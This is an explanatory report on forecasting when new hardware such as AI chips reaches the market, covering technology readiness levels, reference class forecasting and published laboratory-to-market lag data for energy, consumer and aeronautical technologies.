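# Forecasting when new hardware will be deployed: laboratory-to-field lags, expert panels and AI chips

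## How lags and expert judgement are used to forecast deployment dates

Forecasting the deployment of new hardware means estimating when a device that has only been demonstrated will go on sale, and when buyers will be able to depend on it. Companies planning factories and governments drafting rules want these dates years in advance. Forecasters base their estimates on how long comparable technologies took and on what people who know the device expect.

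A *laboratory demonstration* is the first test in which a device performs its intended function under laboratory conditions. *Market introduction* is the date when customers can first buy a product that uses the technology. *Reliable deployment* is a stricter condition that requires routine use outside the laboratory, by users who depend on the device, at a stated level of performance and uptime (the share of time it works). A *lag* is the time between a stated start and end event, here usually from laboratory demonstration to market introduction or reliable deployment. Measured lags range from a few years to decades, and many demonstrated devices never reach the market.

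AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Proposed hardware includes chips that compute with light instead of electric current, and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or around a chip to secure it or verify how its owner uses it.

### From a working device to a product

Customers need many copies of a device that keep working inside a machine someone else designed, which is harder to achieve than getting one to work once on a bench with its builders present.

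Yield, the share of manufactured units that work, is one part of the difference. A laboratory can report a single success after ninety-nine failed copies, but a factory can't operate with that failure rate. *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*, a National Academies study of how new materials reach products, with cases up to 1998, covers the example of copper wiring in chips. Engineers had known for more than 30 years that copper would make chips faster, because it resists current about 40 per cent less than the aluminium then in use. But copper atoms spread into silicon and stop the transistors from working, and nobody had an easy way to lay down copper wires evenly enough for a high yield. In 1986 researchers identified a reliable barrier to keep the copper in place. IBM demonstrated copper wiring on a manufacturing line in 1989 and announced chips that used it in 1997,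 eight years later.

Proving reliability also delays deployment, because a week of bench testing will not reveal a fault that takes two years of heat and vibration to develop. Pratt & Whitney, a maker of jet engines, had turbine blades grown as single metal crystals by the end of the 1960s, but such blades did not reach the market until 1982. Part of the delay came from a military test in which some blades of an earlier, related design failed. Confidence in the technology fell, and the company spent five years on intense research into the remaining metallurgical problems. Low yield also kept the blades expensive until engineers developed better furnaces and process controls.

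A device that survives still has to fit into a larger system. A new AI chip must exchange data with memory and other chips, in a server with a power supply and cooling designed for a different component. It also needs software, above all a compiler that translates existing programs into instructions the chip can run. Software matures separately from the chip. On NASA's software maturity scale, a prototype that works in its real setting may still have bugs and limited documentation, and the top level requires a permanent engineering team to support the software.

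Costs remain uncertain for a long time. The National Academies advise against anything beyond rudimentary cost analysis while a technology is still a laboratory concept, because too much can change and a discouraging early estimate could end promising work. Suppliers' capabilities can also disrupt plans. US Air Force researchers developing titanium aluminide, a light alloy for engines, spent years on a method that started from metal powder. In 1975 an executive at a titanium company told them that his industry was not equipped for powder and that they should cast the metal instead. After switching to casting, they needed about another decade to produce alloys that they could work into engine parts.

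Certification, the formal proof that a product meets its industry's standards, takes longer where failure does more harm. The time increases from sporting goods to electronics to cars to aircraft, and can approach the life of a patent for the most demanding uses. Chips have an advantage because a computer crash is rarely fatal in itself, and because computers are modular, so a manufacturer can change one component without redesigning the rest.

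The same study divides the path into five phases and gives a typical duration for each. Basic research takes from 5 to more than 20 years, and developing a material into a proven concept takes 3 to 10. Scaling up from laboratory to prototype production can take anywhere from no time to more than 20 years. The transition to full production and the integration into a final product take 2 to 5 years each, so these late phases are fairly predictable compared with the scale-up. People in the field call the scale-up phase the "valley of death". It can be the most expensive phase of research, and many in industry think government should pay for it, while many federal policy makers think industry should. The committee behind the study also cautions that real projects skip phases or run several at once, so these durations are not a timetable.

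### The nine technology readiness levels

Engineers rate a device's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, sets out the versions that several agencies use. The table paraphrases the Department of Defense wording and adds the three events defined above.

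| TRL | What engineers have achieved | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed and reported the basic principles | |
| 2 | They have formulated an application, still speculative | |
| 3 | Experiments support the predicted behaviour of separate parts | |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory, in improvised hardware | Laboratory demonstration (about here) |
| 5 | The parts work together in a realistic simulated environment | |
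| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment | |
| 7 | A near-final prototype works in the real operating environment | |
| 8 | The final system has passed its tests under expected conditions | Market introduction (usually near here) |
| 9 | The final system has done its job in actual operation | Reliable deployment (at the earliest) |

GAO places laboratory demonstrations at around level 4. Market introduction is harder to place because the scale measures technical maturity and has no level for sales. A company can start selling a device before testing is complete, or never sell a fully tested one.

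Technology readiness level 9 is necessary for reliable deployment but does not guarantee it. NASA assigns level 9 to a system once it has operated successfully in an actual mission, and NASA may build only one copy, whereas an AI chip has to work in large numbers. To assess readiness for volume production, the Department of Defense keeps a separate ten-level manufacturing scale, which tracks yield, cost and suppliers and ends with full-rate production. Another scale covers integration between components.

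Technology readiness levels rank a device's maturity but do not measure the time between levels, so a device at level 6 of 9 is not necessarily two-thirds of the way to deployment. Estimating that time requires a separate exercise. GAO describes one, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, in which assessors list the work each step requires, its cost, how long it will take and the likelihood that it cannot be done.

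Some evidence links starting low on the scale with long delays. In GAO's comparison of four development programmes, the Comanche helicopter began with technologies at levels 3 to 5 and overran its schedule by 120 per cent. An anti-armour munition began at levels 2 and 3 and overran by 62 per cent. A satellite with a solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with controls at level 8 had no delay. Four cases can't establish how large the effect is, and GAO adds that changes in funding and scope also delayed the Comanche. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make jet engines quieter, are an example of fast development. NASA reports that they went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

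On its technology readiness scale, NASA puts a major improvement to a proven device back at level 1, while the original stays at level 9. A forecaster counting the years to deployment therefore has to specify which version of the device they mean.

### The outside view and the inside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two types of information that a forecaster may hold. Singular information concerns the case at hand: for a new chip, its test results, its design, and the money and people behind it. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. Forecasters who build an estimate from the details of the case take the *inside view*, and those who start from the record of similar cases take the *outside view*. The similar cases form the *reference class*. (Some people now use "outside view" for more than this, as LessWrong's *inside outside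 view* notes. The narrow meaning applies here.)

The two psychologists found that people rely on singular information (details of the case at hand) even when they have little of it, and that plans made this way usually allow too little time. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) likewise attributes overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Part of the reason is that small risks of delay compound. Suppose a chip must meet seven requirements on schedule (yield, reliability, integration, software, cost, supply and certification) and has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each. If the requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all seven on schedule is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. An engineer can therefore be right that each requirement is manageable even though the schedule as a whole is slightly more likely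 than not to slip.

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

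Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's to show the effect. A team in Israel was writing a curriculum for a new school subject, and its members privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same point. He recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later. This is a single anecdote, and people retell it because the outside view came out right. But the expert already knew how comparable teams had done when he wrote down his first estimate, and nobody had asked him about them. Interviewers who question experts about a chip can ask both for their estimate and for how long comparable chips took.

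Larger samples point the same way, though they cover transport projects rather than hardware. Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts for railways were off by 44.7 per cent on average, and that forecasts for transport projects did not improve over 70 years of data. If poor data or crude models were to blame, the errors should have averaged out near zero and shrunk as methods improved. He attributes them to optimism and, where money is at stake, to deliberate misrepresentation. Both could plausibly affect the people who know a new device best, since they are often building it. The transport data cannot show whether these biases distort hardware dates as much as railway budgets.

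Past lags include delays from causes outside the device, whether or not anyone foresaw them. A specialist can easily miss such delays. In the early 1990s the chip industry moved from bipolar transistors to CMOS transistors, which drew less power, and for a time IBM put that change ahead of its copper research. A copper specialist in 1989 could have judged the barrier layer perfectly and still have forecast a deployment date that was wrong by years.

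A reference class gives the same forecast for two chips first demonstrated in the same year, even if one has a pilot production line and the other has lost its funding. Specialists know the current state of each device, and much of what they know is never published. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining that knowledge as probabilities or ranges. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* stresses that elicitation should make experts' unpublished knowledge explicit along with the published kind. Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, recommend it for decisions that cannot wait for conclusive evidence. They add that experts can also question a model's assumptions and boundaries.

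The outside view can also be harder to apply to new chips. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss outcomes without precedent and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date at which a novel product will reach the market as an example of a quantity for which a reference class is difficult to identify, because the cases look too different to compare. A forecaster can add cases by widening the class from new types of computing chip to all semiconductor technologies, or to all new hardware, but the added cases are less like the chip in question.

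A forecast can combine past lags with expert judgement. Kahneman and Tversky proposed an estimate between the average for similar cases and the expert's own figure. The less predictable the outcome, the closer the estimate should be to the average. They suggested this procedure as a way to improve practice, but said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

### A stylised AI chip

The calculations use a hypothetical type of AI chip that a laboratory first demonstrated nine years ago and that no company yet sells. They estimate the probability that it will reach the market within the next five years. The nine and the five are convenient numbers for illustration.

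Years are counted from the laboratory demonstration, at about TRL 4, and it is now the end of year 9. The answer is yes if, by the end of year 14, a customer can buy a product that contains the chip. Another prototype does not count, nor does a chip that its maker uses only in its own data centres. The product does not have to work well. A chip that goes on sale in year 13 and breaks down constantly counts as market introduction, though it falls well short of reliable deployment.

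An outside-view forecast can start from the chip's age and its lack of a product. It should compare the chip with past technologies that had also gone nine years without a product, including those that never got one. Someone who knows the chip could add its current readiness level, which might change the forecast considerably. If its makers have reached prototype production, the two remaining phases in the National Academies scheme would take 4 to 10 years in sequence, so only the faster cases would fit within a five-year window. If they have not, they must also finish the scale-up, which can take from no time to more than 20 years. But those figures describe new materials across many industries, and the same study found that chipmakers can sometimes put a promising material or process into products within months.

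## Measured lags and the choice of start and end dates

To measure a lag, researchers must choose which event starts the count and which ends it, and there is no standard choice for either. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) compared earlier definitions of when a technology has become widespread and found thresholds from 1 to 50 per cent of its possible market. Starting points also vary, from the first sketch of an idea to a working prototype, a patent or a first sale, so two careful researchers can report lags for the same device that differ by decades.

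### Thirteen technologies from first test to widespread use

Gross and colleagues searched the literature for technologies with records good enough to establish dates, and chose 13, all of them commercial successes. Nine are consumer goods or other products that use energy, such as the car and the LED light bulb. The other four generate electricity.

They dated three events for each technology. The start is the year someone conceived the product and tested it at laboratory scale, which is close to a laboratory demonstration. Market introduction is the year the product first became commercially available or, for power generation, the year the first commercial units supplied the grid. Widespread use begins when the number of units in service (for power generation, installed capacity) first reaches 20 per cent of its peak. The team accepted a start date from anywhere in the world, but for most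 technologies it took the other two dates from a single country that adopted early.

The median time from start to market introduction was 18 years, with a range of 5 to 37. From market introduction to widespread use the median was again 18 years, with a range of 8 to 46. The whole journey took a median of 32 years, from 20 for the LCD television to 69 for the car. (The two medians of 18 do not add up to 32 because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians of its parts.)

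| Technology and market | Start | Market introduction | Widespread use | Years to market | Further years to widespread use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (global) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb (UK) | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Cash machine and card (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| LED light bulb (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | 10 | over 14 | over 24 |
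| Lithium-ion battery (global) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Video cassette recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
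| Grid-connected solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine (UK) | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 | 5 | 46 |

The gas turbine's 41-year lag is outside the published range of 5 to 37 years. European rules restricted gas-fired generation from 1975 to 1990. The summary figures count those 15 years in the second phase, which makes the two phases 26 and 20 years long but doesn't change the turbine's total.

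Power generation took longer than the other products to reach widespread use, with a median of 43 years against 27. Gross and colleagues suggest this may be because power stations last for decades, so owners replace them slowly, and because engineers need time to build large units. But most of the difference arises before market introduction. The median time to market was 24 years for power generation and 12 for the other products, while the time from there to widespread use was 19 and 15 years. Slow replacement would mainly delay sales after market introduction, so the need to build large units looks like the better explanation. The sample includes only four power technologies, too few to test either explanation well.

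### What the dates stand for

Several of the start dates do not mark laboratory tests. For nuclear power, 1941 is when a British committee proposed uranium as a source of power. For the mobile phone, 1970 is when Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T, presented the concept. The cash machine's history starts with a punched-card system that dispensed oil to tanker drivers. All three choices probably make the lag longer than it would be if counted from the first working device. The video recorder's start date makes its lag too short, because 1956 is when the company Ampex released a working recorder, which someone must have tested earlier.

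Gross and colleagues often choose market dates later than the first sale. Barclays installed cash machines in London in 1967, but they chose 1971, when manufacturers began selling the machines more widely. They date the car to Ford's Model T in 1908, although a history they quote says the American car industry began commercially in 1900. The Japanese company Nichia introduced a white LED in 1996, six years before LED bulbs had a measurable share of lighting in British homes. Under the definition of market introduction used here, the earlier dates are correct, and they shorten the lags to 3 years for the cash machine, 15 for the car and 4 for the LED. Changing just these three dates lowers the median time to market from 18 years to 15.

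The choice of country also affects the measured lag. Manufacturers sold the first large combined-cycle gas turbines to Japan and France in 1970. A forecaster asking when the turbines were first sold anywhere would record a lag of 21 years instead of 41.

The 20 per cent threshold causes a different problem, because it depends on how large the market eventually becomes. Lithium-ion batteries made up half of all rechargeable battery sales by 1998, but by this measure they reached widespread use only in 2006, because the stock kept growing until the data ended in 2016 and so raised the threshold. The car's 69-year lag has the same cause. Americans owned 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and the total first passed a fifth of that in 1954. The result surprised Gross and colleagues, who attribute it as much to a century of growth in population and incomes as to the technology. American drivers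 depended on their cars well before 1954, so the date of widespread use is a poor guide to when a technology was reliably deployed.

For technologies that were still spreading, the team treated the current stock as the peak. This rule would probably have classed LED bulbs as already widespread, because the 4.9 million in British homes in 2016 would have counted as the peak. The team made an exception because LEDs still had under 1 per cent of the lighting market. The exception is sensible, but it shows that even a numerical definition can require judgement about which technologies have finished growing.

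### One technology, several lags

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, collected several possible start and end dates for each of 16 energy technologies, from the steam engine to the compact fluorescent bulb. They wanted to measure the *formative phase*, the early period in which a technology becomes established in its market.

They considered three start dates: the first significant prototype, the first commercial use, and the first commercial use that led to a continuing series of products. End dates included the year of the steepest fall in cost, the year when unit size reached a tenth of its eventual maximum, and the year when 2.5 per cent of potential users had adopted the technology. Their preferred measure runs from the first continuing series to 2.5 per cent adoption. On that measure, the formative phase lasted 22 years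 on average, ranging from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking (a process used in oil refineries) to 85 for the stationary steam engine. Counting from each technology's earliest start date to its latest end date raised the average to 75 years.

The 22-year period starts when makers are already selling the technology in series, so it excludes the time from laboratory to market. For a chip that nobody yet sells, that period has not begun.

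The appendix to the paper does contain the dates needed for the earlier period. Twelve of the 16 technologies have both a first prototype and a first continuing series, and the median time between the two is 18 years, with a range of 3 to 90. That matches the 18 years of Gross and colleagues exactly, but the agreement does not extend to individual technologies. Five appear in both datasets with the necessary dates:

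| Technology | Years to market, Gross and colleagues | Years from prototype to continuing series, Bento and Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 22 (1957 to 1979) | 90 (1887 to 1977) |
| Mobile phone | 13 (1970 to 1983) | 33 (1946 to 1979) |
| Car | 23 (1885 to 1908) | 15 (1873 to 1888) |
| Nuclear power | 18 (1941 to 1959) | 3 (1951 to 1954) |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | 5 (1976 to 1981) | 7 (1973 to 1980) |

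For nuclear power, one lag runs from a British committee report to the first commercial reactors in France, and the other from an experimental American reactor to a Soviet power station. Only the fluorescent bulb has similar lags in both columns. The matching medians therefore weakly support 18 years as a typical lag, but they don't support the figure for any single technology.

The measured lag also depends heavily on whether a first isolated use counts as market introduction. Eleven technologies in the appendix have dates for a prototype, a first commercial use and a continuing series. Their median lag from the prototype is 7 years to the first commercial use and 15 years to the continuing series.

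Wind power illustrates all of these choices. Bento and Wilson date the first wind turbine to 1887 and its first commercial use to 1891, but they find no continuing series of turbines in Denmark until 1977. Gross and colleagues start in 1957 with a three-bladed, 200-kilowatt turbine at Gedser, Denmark, because its design was the prototype for the turbines of the 1970s. Bento and Wilson's dataset does not include solar cells, but the history by Gross and colleagues gives enough dates to make the same comparison.

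| Start event | End event | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| First wind turbine, 1887 | First commercial use, 1891 | 4 |
| First continuing series of wind turbines, 1977 | 2.5 per cent of potential market, 1992 | 15 |
| Gedser turbine, 1957 | First commercial turbine in Denmark, 1979 | 22 |
| Gedser turbine, 1957 | 20 per cent of peak Danish capacity, 1997 | 40 |
| First wind turbine, 1887 | Steepest fall in cost, 2002 | 115 |
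| Silicon solar cell in the laboratory, 1954 | Outdoor panel powering telephone lines, 1955 | 1 |
| Silicon solar cell in the laboratory, 1954 | German programme for grid-connected roofs, 1991 | 37 |
| Silicon solar cell in the laboratory, 1954 | 20 per cent of peak German capacity, 2009 | 55 |
| Photovoltaic effect shown in selenium, late 1870s | 20 per cent of peak German capacity, 2009 | about 130 |

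Each of these figures is correct. The 1-year lag is for powering remote telephone lines, where buyers had few alternatives because the lines need little power and may be expensive to connect to the grid. The 37-year lag is for solar power that competes with ordinary power stations. Its end date, 1991, marks a programme in which the German government paid 70 per cent of the cost of each installation. Counting only sales at an unsubsidised price would require a later end date.

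The choice between 1887 and 1957 as the start date for wind power depends on whether a later design counts as the same technology. 1957, the year of the Gedser turbine, is the better start for turbines of the modern type, but a measure of how long people took to turn wind into a commercial source of electricity has to include the seventy years before it.

### Lags of American products

Marketing researchers have measured similar lags for everyday American goods, and some are much shorter. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied 32 consumer durables, from refrigerators to video games. They measured the lag from the last patent filed before launch to the year substantial sales began. The mean was 8.3 years and the median was 7. The electric knife took less than a year and the dishwasher took 23 years. About two-thirds of the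 products took ten years or less.

The researchers chose the last patent to avoid exaggerating the lag. The first zipper patent dates from 1893 and the modern zipper from 1913, but sales did not take off until the 1930s. Their method counts from 1913. A product is largely complete by its last patent, whereas a laboratory demonstration may still need many years of development. The 8.3-year average is therefore probably too short for a device that has just worked for the first time.

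Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, examined 30 consumer and industrial innovations, including sewing machines, antibiotics and CD players. Bento and Wilson cite the study's averages as 30 years from invention to commercialisation and a further 14 before sales took off. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the years of low sales before takeoff in 30 American markets, apparently the same sample. The lag from commercialisation to the year after that period has a mean of 13.9 years, which agrees with the cited 14, and a median of 10. It was 2 years for the CD player and 37 for the electric blanket.

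The average of 30 years from invention to commercialisation is more than three times the 8.3 years measured by Kohli and colleagues. The two samples differ, but some products appear in both with almost identical market dates. Both put the launch of the cellular telephone in 1983, and their dates for the video recorder are a year apart. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of start date, since an invention can precede the last patent by decades. For a device that has already been demonstrated in the laboratory, 30 years may be too long an estimate, and 8.3 years is too short.

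### What lengthens or shortens a lag

A *ready substitute* is a technology that can replace an existing one without new infrastructure, institutions or habits of use. Wind turbines could feed an electricity grid that already existed. People had to find uses for steam engines in mines and factories, and buyers had to learn what to do with them. Bento and Wilson sorted their technologies by this property and found that the formative phase averaged 17 years for five ready substitutes and 31 years for six technologies that were not ready substitutes. The remaining five fell in between.

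The difference is less certain than the two averages suggest. Bento and Wilson assigned the categories by their own judgement and tested the difference only at an 80 per cent confidence level, which is looser than the usual 95. They call the result indicative. The difference also depends heavily on the stationary steam engine, at 85 years. Without it, the slower group's average falls from 31 years to about 20, and the gap between the groups shrinks to roughly three years.

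Gross and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years to reach widespread use, and products that created a new market took 35.5 years. Again, most of the difference arises before market introduction (10 years against 21), and the later phase is nearly the same length for both (15 against 16.5). One would expect missing infrastructure to slow sales after launch at least as much. Perhaps developers of replacement products already know what buyers want and can start selling sooner, but the data cannot show this. Two of the four new-market products, the cash machine and the video recorder, took no longer than the typical replacement.

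Infrastructure can still determine the lag in a particular case. Mobile phones needed transmission towers, and Kohli and colleagues list such complementary products among the reasons sales stay low after development is complete. Rules can also delay a working technology, as they did with gas turbines in Britain. The restriction ended in 1990, as the electricity market was opening to competition, and gas turbines then took only five years to reach a fifth of their peak capacity.

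Strong demand appears to explain the shortest lags. The formative phase lasted 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, 7 for jet aircraft and 13 for nuclear power. Bento and Wilson link all three phases to the Second World War and its aftermath, when military customers cared little about price and companies shared intellectual property. All three technologies are large and complex, so a large technology need not start slowly. In the whole sample, neither unit size nor initial cost had a clear effect on the length of the phase. Weak demand seems to lengthen lags. Gross and colleagues note that individual customers barely notice the main benefit of wind and solar power, which is lower emissions.

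Suppliers can also cause delays. Kohli and colleagues give reasons including a developer without the money to promote a product, a supply chain that does not yet exist, and a large company that holds a product back to protect sales of its current one. They mention chip fabrication as a case in which acceptable yields take time to achieve. Products that waited longer for launch also tended to take longer to reach peak sales afterwards (the correlation was 0.68), which suggests that the same obstacles often persist.

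Once a product is on sale, competitors seem to speed up its adoption. Agarwal and Bayus found that the entry of new firms explained the timing of a sales takeoff better than any other factor they tested, including falling prices. Their explanation, summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, is that the first products in a new market are primitive and rivals improve them. The finding concerns the wait between a first sale and a mass market, so it is of little use for estimating how long a device remains in the laboratory.

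### Whether lags have become shorter

If technology now reaches the market faster than it used to, forecasts based on lags from the early twentieth century would give dates that are too late. The table of 13 technologies seems to show such a speed-up. All seven with a start date of 1957 or earlier took at least 18 years to reach the market, and all six with a later start date took 13 years or less.

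But the newer technologies are also of a different kind. The earlier seven include all four power technologies and three of the four products that created new markets. The later six are the five replacement products and the cash machine. The shift from power stations to light bulbs and televisions could produce the whole pattern even if technologies in general were not developing faster. Gross and colleagues say only that recent products appear to have developed faster and that a larger sample is needed to confirm this. They also warn that their definition of widespread use favours recent products, whose markets are still growing.

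Lags also appear to have shortened in the American data on takeoff. In the table of Bayus and colleagues, the 15 markets that opened before 1945 took an average of 18.9 years from commercialisation to takeoff, and the 15 that opened later took 8.8. Part of this difference arises because the sample includes only markets that had already taken off, which excludes the slowest of the recent ones. The electric blanket, which took 37 years, is in the sample, but an equally slow product launched in 1984 would have taken off in 2021, too late for a paper published in 2007.

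Kohli and colleagues found no trend in the length of the period before launch, and its correlation with the year of launch was only 0.02. They sorted products by the year in which the wait ended, so a slow recent case was as likely to be included as a slow old one. This makes their evidence less exposed to the problem that affects the takeoff data. However, they counted from the last patent, so their measure would miss any acceleration in earlier research.

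Bento and Wilson found no clear trend in the length of formative phases either, although the oldest technology they studied had the longest one. They cite one earlier study that found faster takeoffs for products introduced after the Second World War, and others that found no acceleration in the spread of consumer goods.

The case for shorter lags is stronger for the period after a product goes on sale than for the period before it. A forecaster estimating when a product will go on sale has no good reason to shrink old lags by a fixed percentage. A safer check is to repeat the calculation with recent cases of the same kind and see whether the forecast changes much. If it does, the forecast should show both results.

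### A rule for writing the events down

None of these datasets measures reliable deployment, because they record when products went on sale and how many people used them but not how often the products failed. For most technologies, reliable deployment probably falls somewhere between market introduction and widespread use. In the data of Gross and colleagues, the median lags to those two points are 18 and 32 years, a range too wide to substitute for a definition of reliable deployment. The range can also be wrong when a company depends every day on a device that it builds for itself and never sells, since that device has no market introduction.

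A forecaster can avoid most of the trouble described above by writing three statements before collecting any lags.

1. *Start event.* Name the device, the function it must perform and the minimum result, narrowly enough to settle whether an earlier design counts. Take the date of the first documented test that meets the description. A proposal, a patent without a working device or a test of a single component does not qualify.
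2. *End event.* Name the product, the buyer and the place. State whether a single custom order or a subsidised trial is enough, and whether the date is that of the announcement, the order or the delivery.
3. *Test of "reliable".* Name the work the device must do, the number of independent users, the level of performance, the uptime and the period over which it must last. Say what evidence will settle the matter, since operators may not publish their failures.

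The same statements apply to every past technology in the comparison. If a published date marks some other event, the forecaster should look up the right date or leave the case out. Where two dates are defensible, it is better to keep both and calculate the lag each way, much as Bento and Wilson did.

For the hypothetical AI chip that a laboratory demonstrated nine years ago, the start event could be the first documented laboratory test in which the chip's basic parts worked together to run a complete AI model at a stated accuracy. The end event could be the first delivery of a product containing the chip to a paying customer anywhere in the world who is independent of its maker, provided other customers can order the same product.

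A forecaster could define reliable deployment as three independent customers each running at least 1,000 of the chips on everyday work for 12 months, at 90 per cent or more of the advertised speed and with 99 per cent uptime. These numbers are only examples, but small changes to them can move the date. Raising the uptime requirement to 99.9 per cent, for instance, cuts the permitted downtime from about 88 hours a year to fewer than nine. A chip might meet the looser standard years before the stricter one, so the forecaster has to choose a standard before estimating a date.

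## Turning past lags into a probability

To estimate how likely a chip is to go on sale between its ninth and fourteenth years, a forecaster needs more than the median time past technologies took to reach the market, which was 18 years. The estimate also depends on how widely the lags vary around that median, and on how many technologies never reached the market and so left no lag to measure.

### Step times from NASA

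Peisen and colleagues (1999), in *Case Studies*, asked NASA staff how long 19 aeronautical technologies had taken to climb each step of the technology readiness scale. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, reprinted the answers and tested ways of forecasting from them. Seven of the records stop at level 6. The other twelve run to level 9, and adding up their steps gives these lags in years:

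| Technology | Level 4 to 8 | Level 6 to 9 | Level 4 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface movement advisor (airport software) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Flow visualisation | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Runway grooves | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Particle imaging of airflow | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Engine monitoring | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Graphite-fibre bushings | 7.6 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Fly-by-light controls | 8.5 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
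| Wing for small aircraft | 8.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| Propfan engine | 12.0 | 9.5 | 13.0 |
| Electro-expulsive de-icing | 8.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Supercritical wing | 15.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Tiltrotor | 31.0 | 19.0 | 42.0 |

Level 4 is roughly a laboratory demonstration and level 8 is usually near market introduction, although some technologies, such as runway grooves, are not sold the way chips are.

The tiltrotor, the technology of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, spent 22 years between levels 5 and 6. No other step by any of the 19 technologies took more than 12 years. Including the tiltrotor raises the mean lag between levels 4 and 9 from 8.6 years to 11.4, but the median only from 9.5 to about 9.8. GPS, which is not in the sample, took 10.6 years between the same two levels, according to the dates in *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012).

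Many short lags and a few very long ones make a skewed distribution, which forecasters often model as *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. Under this model, no lag can be negative, and a lag of at least twice the median is as likely as one of at most half the median.

The NASA figures are rough, even though they include decimals. Staff gave the dates from memory, and Peisen and colleagues smoothed the times where staff could not recall a date. The graphite-fibre bushings, for example, are listed at exactly 1.9 years for each of their eight steps, which looks like a remembered total divided by eight.

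El-Khoury and Kenley measured schedule risk by the standard deviation of the time remaining until level 9. It exceeds 10 years through level 5 and falls to 5.6 years at level 6. They think this supports GAO's advice to bring a technology to at least level 7 before engineering a product around it. But the sharp fall comes almost entirely from the tiltrotor, whose 22-year step drops out of the calculation at level 6. Without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6. A device at level 6 has fewer steps left, so its remaining time should be less uncertain, but these data cannot show that most of the risk disappears at that point.

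### How uncertain the median is

With so few cases, another sample of similar technologies could have had quite a different median. El-Khoury and Kenley compared three ways of calculating a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median.

The simplest method uses only the ranking of the cases. Each technology's lag has an even chance of falling below the true median, so the number below it behaves like the number of heads in 19 coin tosses. Four heads or fewer, or 15 or more, come up about 2 per cent of the time, so an interval from the fifth-ranked value to the fifteenth misses the true median about that often. For the step from level 5 to level 6, the median is 1 year and the interval runs from 0.5 to 2 years. Neither figure would change if the tiltrotor's lag were 220 years instead of 22. The whole lag from level 4 to level 9 has only twelve cases, and the same reasoning gives an interval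 from the third-ranked value to the tenth, or 3.4 to 14 years.

*An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (Kenley and El-Khoury, 2012) explains another method, the *bootstrap*. A computer draws 19 values at random from the 19 in the list, allowing repeats, and records their median. It does this many times, and the spread of the recorded medians gives the interval. The bootstrap produced the narrowest intervals for every step except the last, and El-Khoury and Kenley recommend it for small, skewed samples. Its 50 per cent and 95 per cent intervals can be identical, because the median of each draw is usually a value already in the list. Smoothing the draws removes this problem. The third method adapts a formula for large samples.

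These intervals estimate the median lag, so a forecaster who quotes one as the likely range for a particular chip will sound far too certain. Seven of the 19 technologies fell outside the 0.5 to 2 years given above for the step from level 5 to level 6. More data would narrow the interval around the median, but individual technologies would vary as much as before.

### Forecasting from a technology's own earlier steps

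A project manager usually knows how long a device's earlier steps took. If devices that were slow in earlier steps also tend to be slow in later ones, those times should improve the forecast.

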